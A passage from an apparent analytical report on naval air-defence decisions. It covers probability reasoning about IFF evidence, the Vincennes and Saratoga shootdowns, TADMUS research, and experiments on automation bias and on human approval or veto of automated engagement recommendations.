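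The TAO sees the same blank IFF field in both cases. The difference between 72% and 15% comes entirely from the condition of the equipment, which the combat systems coordinator is more likely than the TAO to know. IFF faults also affected the USS Gettysburg before it shot down an aircraft in 2024.

If the crew think it equally likely that the IFF is working or faulty, *f* averages 16% and the probability that the silent contact is a missile is about 25%. They can refine this estimate by checking whether aircraft they already know to be friendly answer. If five such aircraft all answer, the equipment is probably working, and the probability rises to about 45%. If two of the five are silent, a fault is almost certain, and the probability falls to about 15%. These figures assume that replies from different aircraft fail independently. The check takes a few seconds and requires no new sensor.

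### When the odds justify a shot

Let *p* be the chance that the contact is a missile, *A* the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and *B* the cost of letting a missile through. If the ship fires, it risks the cost *A* with probability 1 − *p*. If it never fires, it risks the cost *B* with probability *p*. Firing has the lower expected cost when:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which means *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

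If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a wrong engagement, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Both 72% and 15% exceed it, so firing is correct under the formula even when the IFF is faulty and the contact is 85% likely to be friendly.

This result depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be, which sensor data cannot provide. The invented scores for the Aegis monitoring agent treated the opposite error as worse, which put the threshold at about 92%. A commander who orders weapons tight also requires much more certainty than 9%, and the TAO has to follow that order whatever threshold the formula gives.

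The formula also assumes every shot works. If an interceptor stops the missile only half the time, firing prevents half the expected loss, and the threshold rises to *A*/(*A* + 0.5*B*), or about 17%. The crew with the faulty IFF, at 15%, is then below the threshold and should hold fire.

A more serious limitation is that the formula compares firing now with never firing. A TAO can usually do something else first, such as asking the carrier whether one of its jets is on that bearing. Suppose this check clears 90% of friendly aircraft and 1% of missiles, and the delay gives a real missile an extra 2% chance of getting through. The table shows the expected loss from each choice as a multiple of *A*, assuming that *B* is again ten times *A* and that interceptors otherwise always work.

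| Choice | IFF working (72% missile) | IFF faulty (15% missile) |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Fire now | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Check, then fire unless the check clears the contact | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The check is barely worth the delay when IFF is working, but it cuts the expected loss by about 85% when IFF is faulty, even though the probability was already above the firing threshold. The crew with faulty IFF should accept the delay unless it gives a missile more than about a 51% chance of getting through, compared with a limit of only about 2.4% for the crew with working IFF.

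Calling the carrier takes up little of the available time when the contact is seven minutes away, but there is no time to call when a sea-skimming missile is approaching at 850 m/s.

### Calibration and changed conditions

These calculations depend on accurate probabilities. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so about 70% of the contacts given a 70% chance of being hostile turn out to be hostile. Calibration matters most near the firing threshold. If the threshold is 9%, a model that gives 15% when the true chance is 5% changes the decision from holding fire to shooting. An error of the same size between 85% and 95% doesn't change the decision, because both values are above the threshold.

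The crew needs forecasts that are well calibrated and that also give different probabilities for missiles and friendly aircraft. If 5% of all tracks are missiles, software that assigns every track a 5% chance of being a missile is perfectly calibrated but does not help the crew distinguish a missile from a friendly jet.

Engineers can check calibration by grouping past forecasts by their stated probability and counting the outcomes, but this takes many cases. Of 20 contacts given a 70% chance of being hostile, about 14 should turn out to be, but chance could easily produce anything from 10 to 18. A model might well pass even if only 55% of such contacts were hostile over the long run. Wars seldom provide enough cases, as the 11 American Patriot engagements in Iraq show. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on exercises and simulations, in which missiles are far more common than on an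 ordinary patrol.

This can make the model poorly calibrated once the software is deployed at sea. Suppose a developer builds the 5% starting figure into a model, which correctly learns that silence on working IFF means a 72% chance of a missile. In quiet waters where only one new track in 200 is a missile, the correct probability is about 20%. During a raid in which half of the new tracks are missiles, it is about 98%. A model that still reports 72% is wrong in both situations, even though the sensors and the aircraft have not changed.

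A crew can correct for this if it knows what starting figure the software assumes. Correcting for a new type of drone or kind of jamming is harder if the training data didn't include it, because the model may assign a confident probability to an object unlike anything in that data.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A second sensor adds less than it appears to if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF 30% of the time, so that one unanswered query gives a 15% chance that the contact is a missile. Another ship then queries the contact and also gets no reply. If the software treats the two failures as independent, it calculates that a friendly aircraft would leave both queries unanswered only 9% of the time, and raises the probability of a missile to 37%. A third unanswered query raises it to 66%.

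If the failures come from broken transponders on the aircraft, all three ships get no reply for the same reason, and the probability should stay at 15%. But if the fault is in the first ship's receiver, and the second ship's IFF misses friendly aircraft only 2% of the time, the second missing reply is new evidence and raises the probability to about 90%. The crew therefore needs to know where the fault is before it can judge how much another ship's report should change the probability.

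In their design study for an air and missile defence aid, Jones and colleagues list methods for combining correlated data as a separate group. These methods can help with radars, but not with every kind of repetition in a combat information centre (CIC). For example, two ships may both show "hostile" because one copied the other's label over Link 16, and three sailors may give the same report because they all heard it on the same voice circuit.

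### The USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes shootdown shows how a crew can misread accurate data. The Aegis cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. In the official investigation, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony almost second by second.

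The radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away at 06:47 GMT. Its transponder was sending a Mode III IFF code, which airliners use but military aircraft can use too. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor looked at the airline schedule but did not recognise the track as Flight 655.

At about 06:50 he reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. Sailors repeated "F-14" over the internal circuits, and an operator put that tag on the large screens in front of the captain.

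The investigators concluded that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor's IFF display showed replies from a chosen area, called a range gate, which did not move with the selected track. He had set it near Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the ship could have picked up a parked fighter's reply. Aegis, which matched IFF replies to tracks, recorded only Mode III from the airliner. Another operator queried the airliner again and also got only Mode III.

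A Mode II reply from the aircraft would have been strong evidence that it was military, because Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send one. The crew had probably received a real Mode II reply from another aircraft and attributed it to the wrong one.

Captain William Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data link to check the identification. Around then, someone in the CIC stood up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. He held fire at 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar transmissions confirming that the aircraft was a fighter.

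During the next minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator who helped to manage the tracks, began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. He used every gap on the busy voice circuit and was eventually shouting. The recorded data contradicted him:

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or remembered by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | One Mode II reply, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
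| Altitude shortly before launch | 12,000 to 12,950 feet, climbing | 6,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | 380 to 385 knots | About 445 knots, increasing |
| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre line | Leaving the route for an attack position |

Aegis radar measurements and altitude reports from the airliner's transponder both showed the climb. Several sailors later remembered 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

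### Why the crew believed the aircraft was descending

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised the investigators that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the reports. Once the operator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two figures on his display. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, even if it is climbing, so ranges mistaken for altitudes could have made the airliner seem to be diving towards the ship as an attacker would.

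In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, blames a reused track number instead. The Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted 4131, the number used by the nearby frigate USS Sides. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told it was descending at 450 knots, but the number had been reassigned to an American jet approaching its carrier. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also examines whether swapped track numbers caused the confusion.

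The investigation's timeline partly supports this explanation. It shows that an operator selected track number 4474 about two minutes before launch, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew wrongly reported. But it gives only one altitude for that aircraft, 11,900 feet, so it cannot show a descent. The US Department of Defense report also found that no two aircraft had shared a track number on Link 11, an older data link than Link 16. That finding rules out one kind of software confusion, but it does not rule out that the captain used an old number.

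Whatever the cause, a glance at a console could have exposed the mistake, because the consoles showed altitude even though the large screens did not. The captain's senior air defence adviser had the correct figure on his console but did not look at it. He said later that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three other members of the watch supported the descent report, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. The captain may therefore have heard the same mistake from several people.

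### How much the evidence should have counted

Some of the evidence that the aircraft was hostile was weak from the start. It did not answer radio warnings, but the investigators thought its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. If an airliner was nearly as likely as a fighter to stay silent, the silence should hardly have changed the odds that the aircraft was a fighter.

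The ship detected no fighter radar either, which should have counted as some evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14. Instead, the captain listed among his reasons for firing that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. None of the three American ships in the area detected the airliner's weather radar, which could have identified it.

The crew's starting assumptions mattered too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. A sailor who relied on those figures would expect nearly every challenged aircraft to be military. However, the figures cover only contacts that had already worried a ship's crew, so they are a poor starting point for judging an aircraft that has just taken off from an airport shared by military and commercial flights. Commercial flights were common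 in the region. At least 1,775 passed through a single air traffic control centre in Oman in one week that July, and Bandar Abbas had ten airline departures scheduled on the day of the shootdown.

The officials who reviewed the case disagreed about whether a better reading of the data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

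Crowe's argument implies a very low firing threshold. If a possible attack is enough to justify firing, correcting the IFF code or the altitude makes little difference unless the correction shows that the aircraft is harmless. Rogers's conduct suggests a somewhat higher threshold, since he waited at 20 miles when one piece of confirming evidence was missing.

### Critics of the investigation

David Carlson, who commanded the USS Sides, saw much the same data and reached a different conclusion. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that he had judged that the track was not a threat because it was slow and climbing, showed no radar transmissions, and would have been the first F-14 known to attack a ship. He stayed silent because he assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser must know something he did not. His own crew recognised the airliner's transponder code at almost the moment the missiles launched.

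Carlson said the ships had enough information to prevent the shootdown and that the investigators had not pursued the point. His criticism is partly fair. Fogarty's report records that Carlson judged the aircraft not to be a threat, but none of its published recommendations deals with how one ship should challenge another's identification.

Other criticism concerns events before the airliner took off. The public version of the report left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters. The U.S. Naval Institute article also says the gunboats turned towards the cruiser at 06:42, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire at them, although according to the official report he had already described them as approaching. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported Carlson's view that the ship's aggressive behaviour had earned it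 the nickname "Robo Cruiser".

The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Pentagon acknowledged in July 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters for at least part of the incident, and that Crowe confirmed this to Congress later that month but denied that Rogers had been the aggressor. He also insisted that the ship's position had played no role in the decision to fire.

The ship's position does not change what the tapes recorded about the airliner's altitude, but the surface battle affected how the crew read that altitude. The battle took up most of the captain's attention, made an air attack seem likely, and at one point led the ship to turn so sharply that books and equipment fell in the CIC. If Rogers could have avoided the battle, as his critics believe, an investigation that treats it as unavoidable wrongly attributes some of the pressure on the crew to bad luck.

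When parts of the findings leaked, Time reported that the blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. The evidence that the sensor readings were correct is strong, because statements from the Sides also supported the IFF code and the climb. Johns Hopkins APL (2009) announced a lecture in which Reuben Pitts, who had led the analysis of the Aegis data, would counter what he considered myths about the case. Cox also accepts the report's account of events but notes its redactions.

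Accurate sensors do not guarantee a good display. The investigators could establish what information Aegis had, but they could not recover what the captain, the TAO and the senior air defence adviser had done at their own consoles, so they could not determine everything these officers had looked at.

### What the TADMUS researchers tested

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects crews of such complex ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme sponsored by the Office of Naval Research, to the Vincennes case and the attack on the USS Stark.

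The researchers put teams through simulated air defence scenarios in a laboratory arranged like a CIC. They varied the workload and how ambiguous the contacts were, degraded selected sensors, and recorded what each person did. One early paper analysed ten team responses to find the causes of common errors. Unlike an investigation of a single shootdown, these experiments could separate errors caused by having too many contacts from errors caused by contacts that were hard to identify.

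In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported that the systems then in use served even experienced officers poorly in baseline tests with demanding coastal peacekeeping scenarios. This suggests that the problems aboard the Vincennes were not just due to one badly prepared crew.

Morrison and colleagues then built a prototype display to support two kinds of reasoning. In recognition-primed reasoning, an officer matches a contact to a familiar pattern and acts on it. This is fast and often works, but an officer who expects an attack may recognise one too readily. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer looks for a story that accounts for all the evidence. This suits ambiguous contacts better, although officers can keep believing a plausible story despite evidence that should rule it out, as happened with the F-14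 story.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, describes a prototype whose design applied decision theory and research on human-computer interaction. Its six modules combined data so that the officer had less to remember and work out.

TADMUS researchers later reported that both their training methods and the display had improved performance under stress. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people, while the display experiments used pairs of a commanding officer and a TAO. Pairs are a sensible way to test whether senior officers understand a display, but they leave out much of what went wrong aboard the Vincennes, where the false altitude came from an operator further down the chain and an adviser passed it to the captain without checking it. The researchers planned a final experiment combining the training and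 the display in a larger air defence team.

### What to show the officer

The official reviewers of the Vincennes case proposed several changes to Aegis. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, and an IFF setting in which the range gate would follow the selected track. Crowe suggested showing whether a contact was ascending or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest.

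Newer software can show a probability, as some Aegis algorithms reportedly do. A display reading "72% missile" would save the tactical action officer (TAO) from doing the calculation, but it would hide the assumption that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was working. The TAO could use the number more safely if the display also showed whether other friendly aircraft were answering IFF interrogations, or when the ship's own IFF was last checked. It should also show the assumed share of missiles among new tracks, because the captain may know that a raid has begun before the software accounts for it.

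The reasons a display gives for a warning can also mislead. It might list no IFF reply, a second ship's failure to get a reply, and an "unknown" label on Link 16 as three separate reasons, though one broken transponder could have caused all of them. Grouping them under a single heading would show the TAO that they may be the same piece of evidence.

TADMUS's results do not show whether probabilities or explanations from a trained model would help. The programme's prototype organised information to suit how officers reason, whereas a trained model adds its own assessment. A fair comparison would have to include contacts the model gets wrong, because a crew may accept its answers without enough checking. If an explanation makes the crew equally confident in right and wrong answers, it could speed up their decisions and still lead them to shoot down more friendly aircraft.

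## Approving, holding or stopping an engagement in the time available

By the time a contact comes within range, the captain has delegated authority and the crew has set the automatic rules. The watch team then works through a short series of reports, checks and orders, each of which gives someone a chance to catch a mistake. The team has about seven minutes to do this for the silent contact at 10,000 feet, but may have no time for a fast sea-skimming missile.

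### From the first report to the trigger

An engagement usually begins with an operator's spoken report to the tactical action officer (TAO), giving the contact's track number, identity, position and movement. The quickest useful check takes a few seconds and consists of selecting the track and reading its height and speed. The senior air defence adviser aboard the USS Vincennes skipped this check. Supervision has become a formality if people pass on a report without looking at the track.

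The combat system may then recommend an engagement. It is most useful for the TAO to ask what triggered the recommendation. If a doctrine statement triggered it, the TAO can check the list of conditions that were met. If "no IFF reply" is on the list, the recommendation already uses the missing reply as evidence. A trained model may not provide such a list, but the TAO can still compare its label with the contact's measured altitude and speed. For example, a contact labelled "cruise missile" should be checked again if it is flying level at 10,000 feet and 340 knots.

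A reviewer in The Naval Review writes that people in British operations rooms still combine much of the information themselves, alongside some automatic tracking and computerised threat evaluation. This gives the crew more chances to notice that a recommendation doesn't fit the information, but it takes time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes from one case study that interfaces contribute to this bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The bias is hard to detect from acceptance rates alone, because if the software is right 98 times out of 100, a perfect supervisor will accept 98 recommendations. A better warning sign is a TAO who spends no longer on ambiguous contacts than on obvious ones, or who accepts errors that instructors plant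 in drills.

An identity check helps only if it uses information that the label was not already based on. For the contact at 10,000 feet, the quickest such check is to ask the carrier whether one of its aircraft is on that bearing. If the voice circuit is busy, the TAO can compare the track with the planned return routes. A second unanswered IFF query does not confirm the label, because the label already takes the lack of an IFF reply into account.

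The tactical action officer (TAO) decides whether to fire, wait or call the captain. The TAO must confirm that the engagement falls within the captain's delegation and the current weapon control order, and should name the target by both track number and bearing. The bearing guards against a reassigned or misheard track number, which may have confused the captain of the Vincennes. An officer who answers only "approved" may be thinking of a different contact from the person who asked, and a captain's silence is even more ambiguous.

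Finally, the missile console operator selects the track and fires. Before firing, the operator can read back its track number and bearing. This catches a wrongly selected track but not a misidentified one, because the operator may have no independent way to tell what the track is.

If the crew has set the system to fire unless vetoed, nobody gives an order to fire, so the checks that accompany an order are lost. The supervisor has to anticipate launches by identifying which tracks already meet the rules for automatic firing and which soon will. A supervisor who first examines a track when the system announces a launch has little chance of stopping the launch in time.

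The time available limits how many contacts even a diligent supervisor can check properly. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants used a decision tree to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 items in two minutes. The error rates of the 18 participants included in the analysis roughly matched a model in which each check took 12 seconds. At that speed, a person can check 10 items properly in two minutes, so with 15, at least five would get a hurried check or none. The task was not naval air defence, and real checks could take more or less time, but the same method suits a combat information centre (CIC). Multiplying the number of contacts by the time a proper check takes shows whether a supervisor can check them all in the time available.

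### Orders that stop an engagement

American and NATO air defence crews use several stop orders that sound alike but have different effects. Wordings vary between manuals, but the usual meanings are roughly these:

| Order | What the crew stops | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Break engage | The engagement of one named target | Depends on the weapon and local procedure |
| Cease fire | Further firing, while it keeps tracking | Normally continue to the target |
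| Hold fire | All firing, as an emergency | The crew keeps them from hitting, if it can |

The difference between "cease fire" and "hold fire" matters most when somebody realises that the target is friendly. A superior who calls "cease fire" may prevent a second launch but still let the first missile hit. "Hold fire" is safer then, provided that everyone on the circuit knows what it means.

Whether the crew can stop an engagement after launch depends on the missile. If the missile needs the ship's illuminator, the crew can cut the illumination, and the missile will probably lose its target. A missile with its own seeker can continue without the ship unless the crew can command it to self-destruct. A missile that has lost its target can still be dangerous because it may find another aircraft, as a Patriot interceptor did near Karbala.

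The time available to stop an engagement after launch depends on the distance to the target. Suppose the ship fires at the 340-knot contact when it is 20 nautical miles away, and the interceptor averages 800 m/s. They close at about 975 m/s and meet after 38 seconds. If somebody needs 15 seconds to recognise the mistake, and the order to abort takes another 10 seconds to reach the operator and take effect, the ship can stop the missile with 13 seconds to spare. If the contact is only 5 nautical miles away at launch, the missile reaches it in under 10 seconds, before anyone has recognised the mistake.

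A captain can save some of that time by letting anyone with contrary information call "hold fire" without first persuading a superior. A mistaken call does little harm when the contact is minutes away, because the ship can resume the engagement, but it could lead to the loss of the ship when a missile is seconds away. It would therefore make sense to let anyone stop an engagement if the target might have a pilot, but to reserve that decision for the tactical action officer and the captain if the target is clearly a missile.

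Crews also need to practise stop orders, because if their drills always end at launch, nobody learns how long an order takes to reach the console. In the USS Gettysburg case, the officer who could have intervened gave no stop order for almost five minutes.

### How the USS Saratoga fired during an exercise

Human approval can also fail when there is plenty of time. Just after midnight on 2 October 1992, the American carrier USS Saratoga fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish warship Muavenet during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean. The missiles hit the bridge, killing five people, including the ship's captain, and seriously injuring 13.

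The Naval Safety Center, now the Naval Safety Command, drew on the Navy's court of inquiry for its account of the accident. An officer in the carrier's combat direction centre had decided at short notice to simulate a missile attack on three ships playing the enemy. He did not make sure that everyone involved knew it was a simulation. A supervisor woke the two sailors who ran the launcher, and one of them at first thought it was an exercise. A lieutenant's urgent tone on the telephone then made them think the threat was real.

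The sailor at the target acquisition console relayed the centre's orders to the launcher. He reached his post at 23:45 and received no briefing. The TAO told him to "take" three contacts, a term that crews use in real engagements.

At about 23:53 he asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. He and the launcher crew had learned that these words meant preparing to fire for real. The weapons coordinator and the TAO did not understand this, and the TAO gave permission. When the order reached the launcher, one of its operators asked, "Is this the real thing?" The console operator replied that it was, without asking the TAO.

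The launcher crew asked the right question, but their circuit reached only the console operator, who was as badly informed as they were. About ten minutes remained before launch, ample time to settle the matter. At 00:02 the TAO asked how soon the launcher would be ready. A minute later he ordered "free and take", which the launcher crew also understood as permission to fire. The missiles launched at 00:04. When the console operator reported the launch, the reply began, "What do you mean, birds away?!" The missiles hit 17 seconds after launch.

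The crew had formally followed an approval procedure, but the tactical action officer was approving steps in a drill while the sailors receiving his approval were preparing an attack.

The court recommended that the crew repeat orders back, that the Navy write standard checklists and terms for firing and non-firing exercises, and that new equipment give the TAO or weapons coordinator command by negation over self-defence weapons. Repeating orders back might not have prevented this accident, because the launcher crew could have repeated "arm and tune" perfectly and still misunderstood it. The word "exercise" would have been more useful, but neither the TAO nor the weapons coordinator used it when instructing the console operator. Requiring the TAO to confirm explicitly before anyone turned the launcher's switches to "arm" would also have exposed the misunderstanding.

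Software can create the same problem if a person approves something without knowing its full effect. Suppose a display prompts an officer to accept the label "hostile" for a track, and an automatic rule engages every hostile track within 20 nautical miles. The officer may think accepting the label only updates the air picture. The display should therefore show that accepting it will also launch a missile.

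### Approval, veto and bad advice in experiments

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared veto, in which the system acts unless the operator objects, with three lower levels of automation. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets in limited time, with high or low demands for replanning. Veto performed best on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake.

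The worst results came from a collaborative setting that predicted when the participant would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Participants used the predictions to try to perfect the whole schedule, and became overwhelmed. The same could happen on a warship if a decision aid displayed a forecast of the whole raid to a TAO who needed to deal with the next missile. However, the participants were attacking planned targets and were not under fire, so the experiment does not show how often a veto would fail in air defence.

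A person asked to approve an engagement can approve bad advice. In a widely used ten-level scale of automation, approval is level 5 and a time-limited veto is level 6. Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* warned that either level could produce automation bias when an operator redirects a Tomahawk land-attack missile in flight. The operator would see the computer's choice without having worked through the alternatives.

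They tested a simpler version of this problem, in which the computer only recommended missiles. The participants were 64 engineering undergraduates who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student used a paper mock-up of the display to choose one missile with ranked recommendations and one without. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

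The students decided faster when they had a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy, but students gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). In response, Cummings and Guerlain had the computer find every missile that could reach the new target but not recommend one.

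A CIC display could follow the same principle by showing which ships can engage a contact without recommending that any of them fire. The evidence for this is limited because the students made only two choices each and had no combat experience. The experiment also compared advice with no advice, and did not test approval against veto.

The newest military evidence suggests that training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from three visual features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In some conditions they received no advice. In the others, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

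For the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

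The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, but the true rate is probably much lower. The 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 44% of them, or roughly 520 trials. The reported rate is based on 516 trials, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected advice. The paper also notes that cadets who did not switch may have been confident in their first answer.

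The experiment is an incomplete guide to a CIC for other reasons too. The cadets formed a view before they saw the advice, whereas a TAO often sees the system's label first. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, so the groups may have differed in more than training. The experiment also did not test for failures to act because the system gave no prompt, which are a major danger under veto.

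### When people reject good advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite of automation bias in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Participants tended to distrust the system's advice, especially when a strike risked heavy harm to civilians. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this distrust. This account is based on the paper's abstract, as quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

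Simulations of decisions to use lethal force, reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, similarly suggest that people may sometimes ignore a decision aid's data altogether.

Both projects concern decisions to use force, but neither reproduces an attack on the participant's own ship. A TAO who declines to fire at a missile may not get another chance, while a soldier can usually reconsider a decision not to strike a building. The fear of being hit could also make the TAO more willing to accept advice.

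The harm from rejecting correct recommendations can easily outweigh the benefit of catching wrong ones. Suppose a system recommends 100 engagements, 95 against real missiles and 5 against friendly aircraft. A supervisor who catches half the mistakes prevents 2.5 wrongful engagements on average. Suppose letting a missile through is ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement. If the supervisor also rejects more than about 0.26% of the correct recommendations, or one in 380, supervision does more harm than good.

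That calculation uses invented numbers and assumes that every interceptor works and that a rejected engagement cannot be retried. The result also depends heavily on the mix of contacts. If 50 of the 100 recommendations were against friendly aircraft, the same supervisor could wrongly reject up to 5% of the correct ones before doing more harm than good. Human approval is therefore most valuable in crowded airspace, and may be harmful in a heavy raid with no friendly aircraft nearby.

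The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make its consequences worse. The researchers acknowledged that their simulation of time pressure may have affected this result. A pathologist examining tissue is also in a very different position from a tactical action officer (TAO).

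A more relevant naval experiment is at an early stage. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues had 35 participants assess threats in a simulated maritime task, as a baseline for a later test with an AI aid. Until researchers add the aid, include some wrong advice and compare approval with veto, navies will have to extrapolate from studies involving drones, photographs and students.

### What Red Sea crews have described

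Combat in the Red Sea provides better evidence of the pressure on crews, but worse evidence of why they made particular decisions. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American naval forces in the Middle East, said in February 2024 that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming ballistic missile. If a proper check takes 12 seconds, a captain with 15 seconds could complete only one, and a captain with 9 seconds could not complete any.

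Captains cannot count on reaching a console within 15 seconds. Cooper's figure therefore suggests that they had delegated at least some ballistic-missile engagements, but the terms of any delegation are not public.

The USS Carney faced 19 targets during its ten-hour battle in October 2023, an average of one every 32 minutes. Whether a tactical action officer (TAO) could examine each one depended on how many arrived together, which cannot be determined from the average.

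In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, according to American officials. The crew may have detected the missile late, missed with earlier shots, or held fire while checking its identity. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, but the public accounts do not establish which is right or whether the gun fired automatically.

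Public descriptions of the Red Sea fighting seldom mention which mode Aegis was in. A crew could have shot down a missile in Automatic, with a person approving the launch, or in Auto-Special, with a supervisor watching. Readers therefore cannot tell from the number of missiles shot down whether human approval helped, delayed the response or played no part.

Successful defence can also hide a low threshold for firing. Suppose two crews each shoot down 20 drones, but one checks every contact carefully while the other fires at any approaching contact that does not answer IFF. If no friendly or civilian aircraft approaches with a broken transponder, both crews finish with the same record. To tell them apart, investigators would need to examine the contacts each crew decided not to engage, which interviews about successful battles rarely cover.

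Officers speaking publicly also cannot disclose classified rules of engagement or automatic settings, and a captain describing a victory has little reason to discuss a doubtful shot. Their estimates of decision time may start from different moments. One officer might count from the first radar detection, another from when the crew recognised a missile.

### Naval defence in the 2026 Iran war

There is even less public information about naval air defence in the 2026 war. Acting Secretary Cao put the total number of drones and missiles defeated in the hundreds, but no public account of any of those engagements seems to record when the crew detected the target, what the system recommended, who approved the shot and how long each step took.

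Reports about AI in the war mainly concern attacks. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) also cites reports that decision-support systems played a central part in American and Israeli operations against Iran.

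A commander planning a strike can usually postpone it if a recommendation looks doubtful, so the use of Maven is weak evidence about what a destroyer's TAO can do when a missile is approaching. Ships also may not have used the same software for defence.

### Is approval at machine speed only nominal?

Critics argue that a person who confirms recommendations too quickly to examine them does not really control the weapon. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, describe two premises behind "meaningful human control": that letting a machine apply force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that pressing a button in response to a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, does not count as control.

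*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgement risks becoming "procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. On this view, the main effect of adding an approval button to a fast system is that someone can be blamed for the result.

Critics often cite Patriot to support this criticism. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* states that operators in the 2003 Iraq war had only ten seconds to veto an engagement. The British inquiry's account of the Tornado shootdown is more detailed and, in one way, more troubling for defenders of human approval. The Patriot crew had about a minute, but the extra time brought almost no independent evidence.

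Commanders also have some choice over the pace of engagements. The Carnegie Endowment's essay discusses how decision-support systems increase the scale and pace at which forces can attack lawful targets. A commander who finds that staff are approving strikes without examining them can attack fewer targets. A destroyer's captain cannot slow an incoming missile, so criticism of unexamined approvals has less force in self-defence. The captain can still decide which contacts the crew must handle quickly, and should not treat an unidentified aircraft as though it were a missile.

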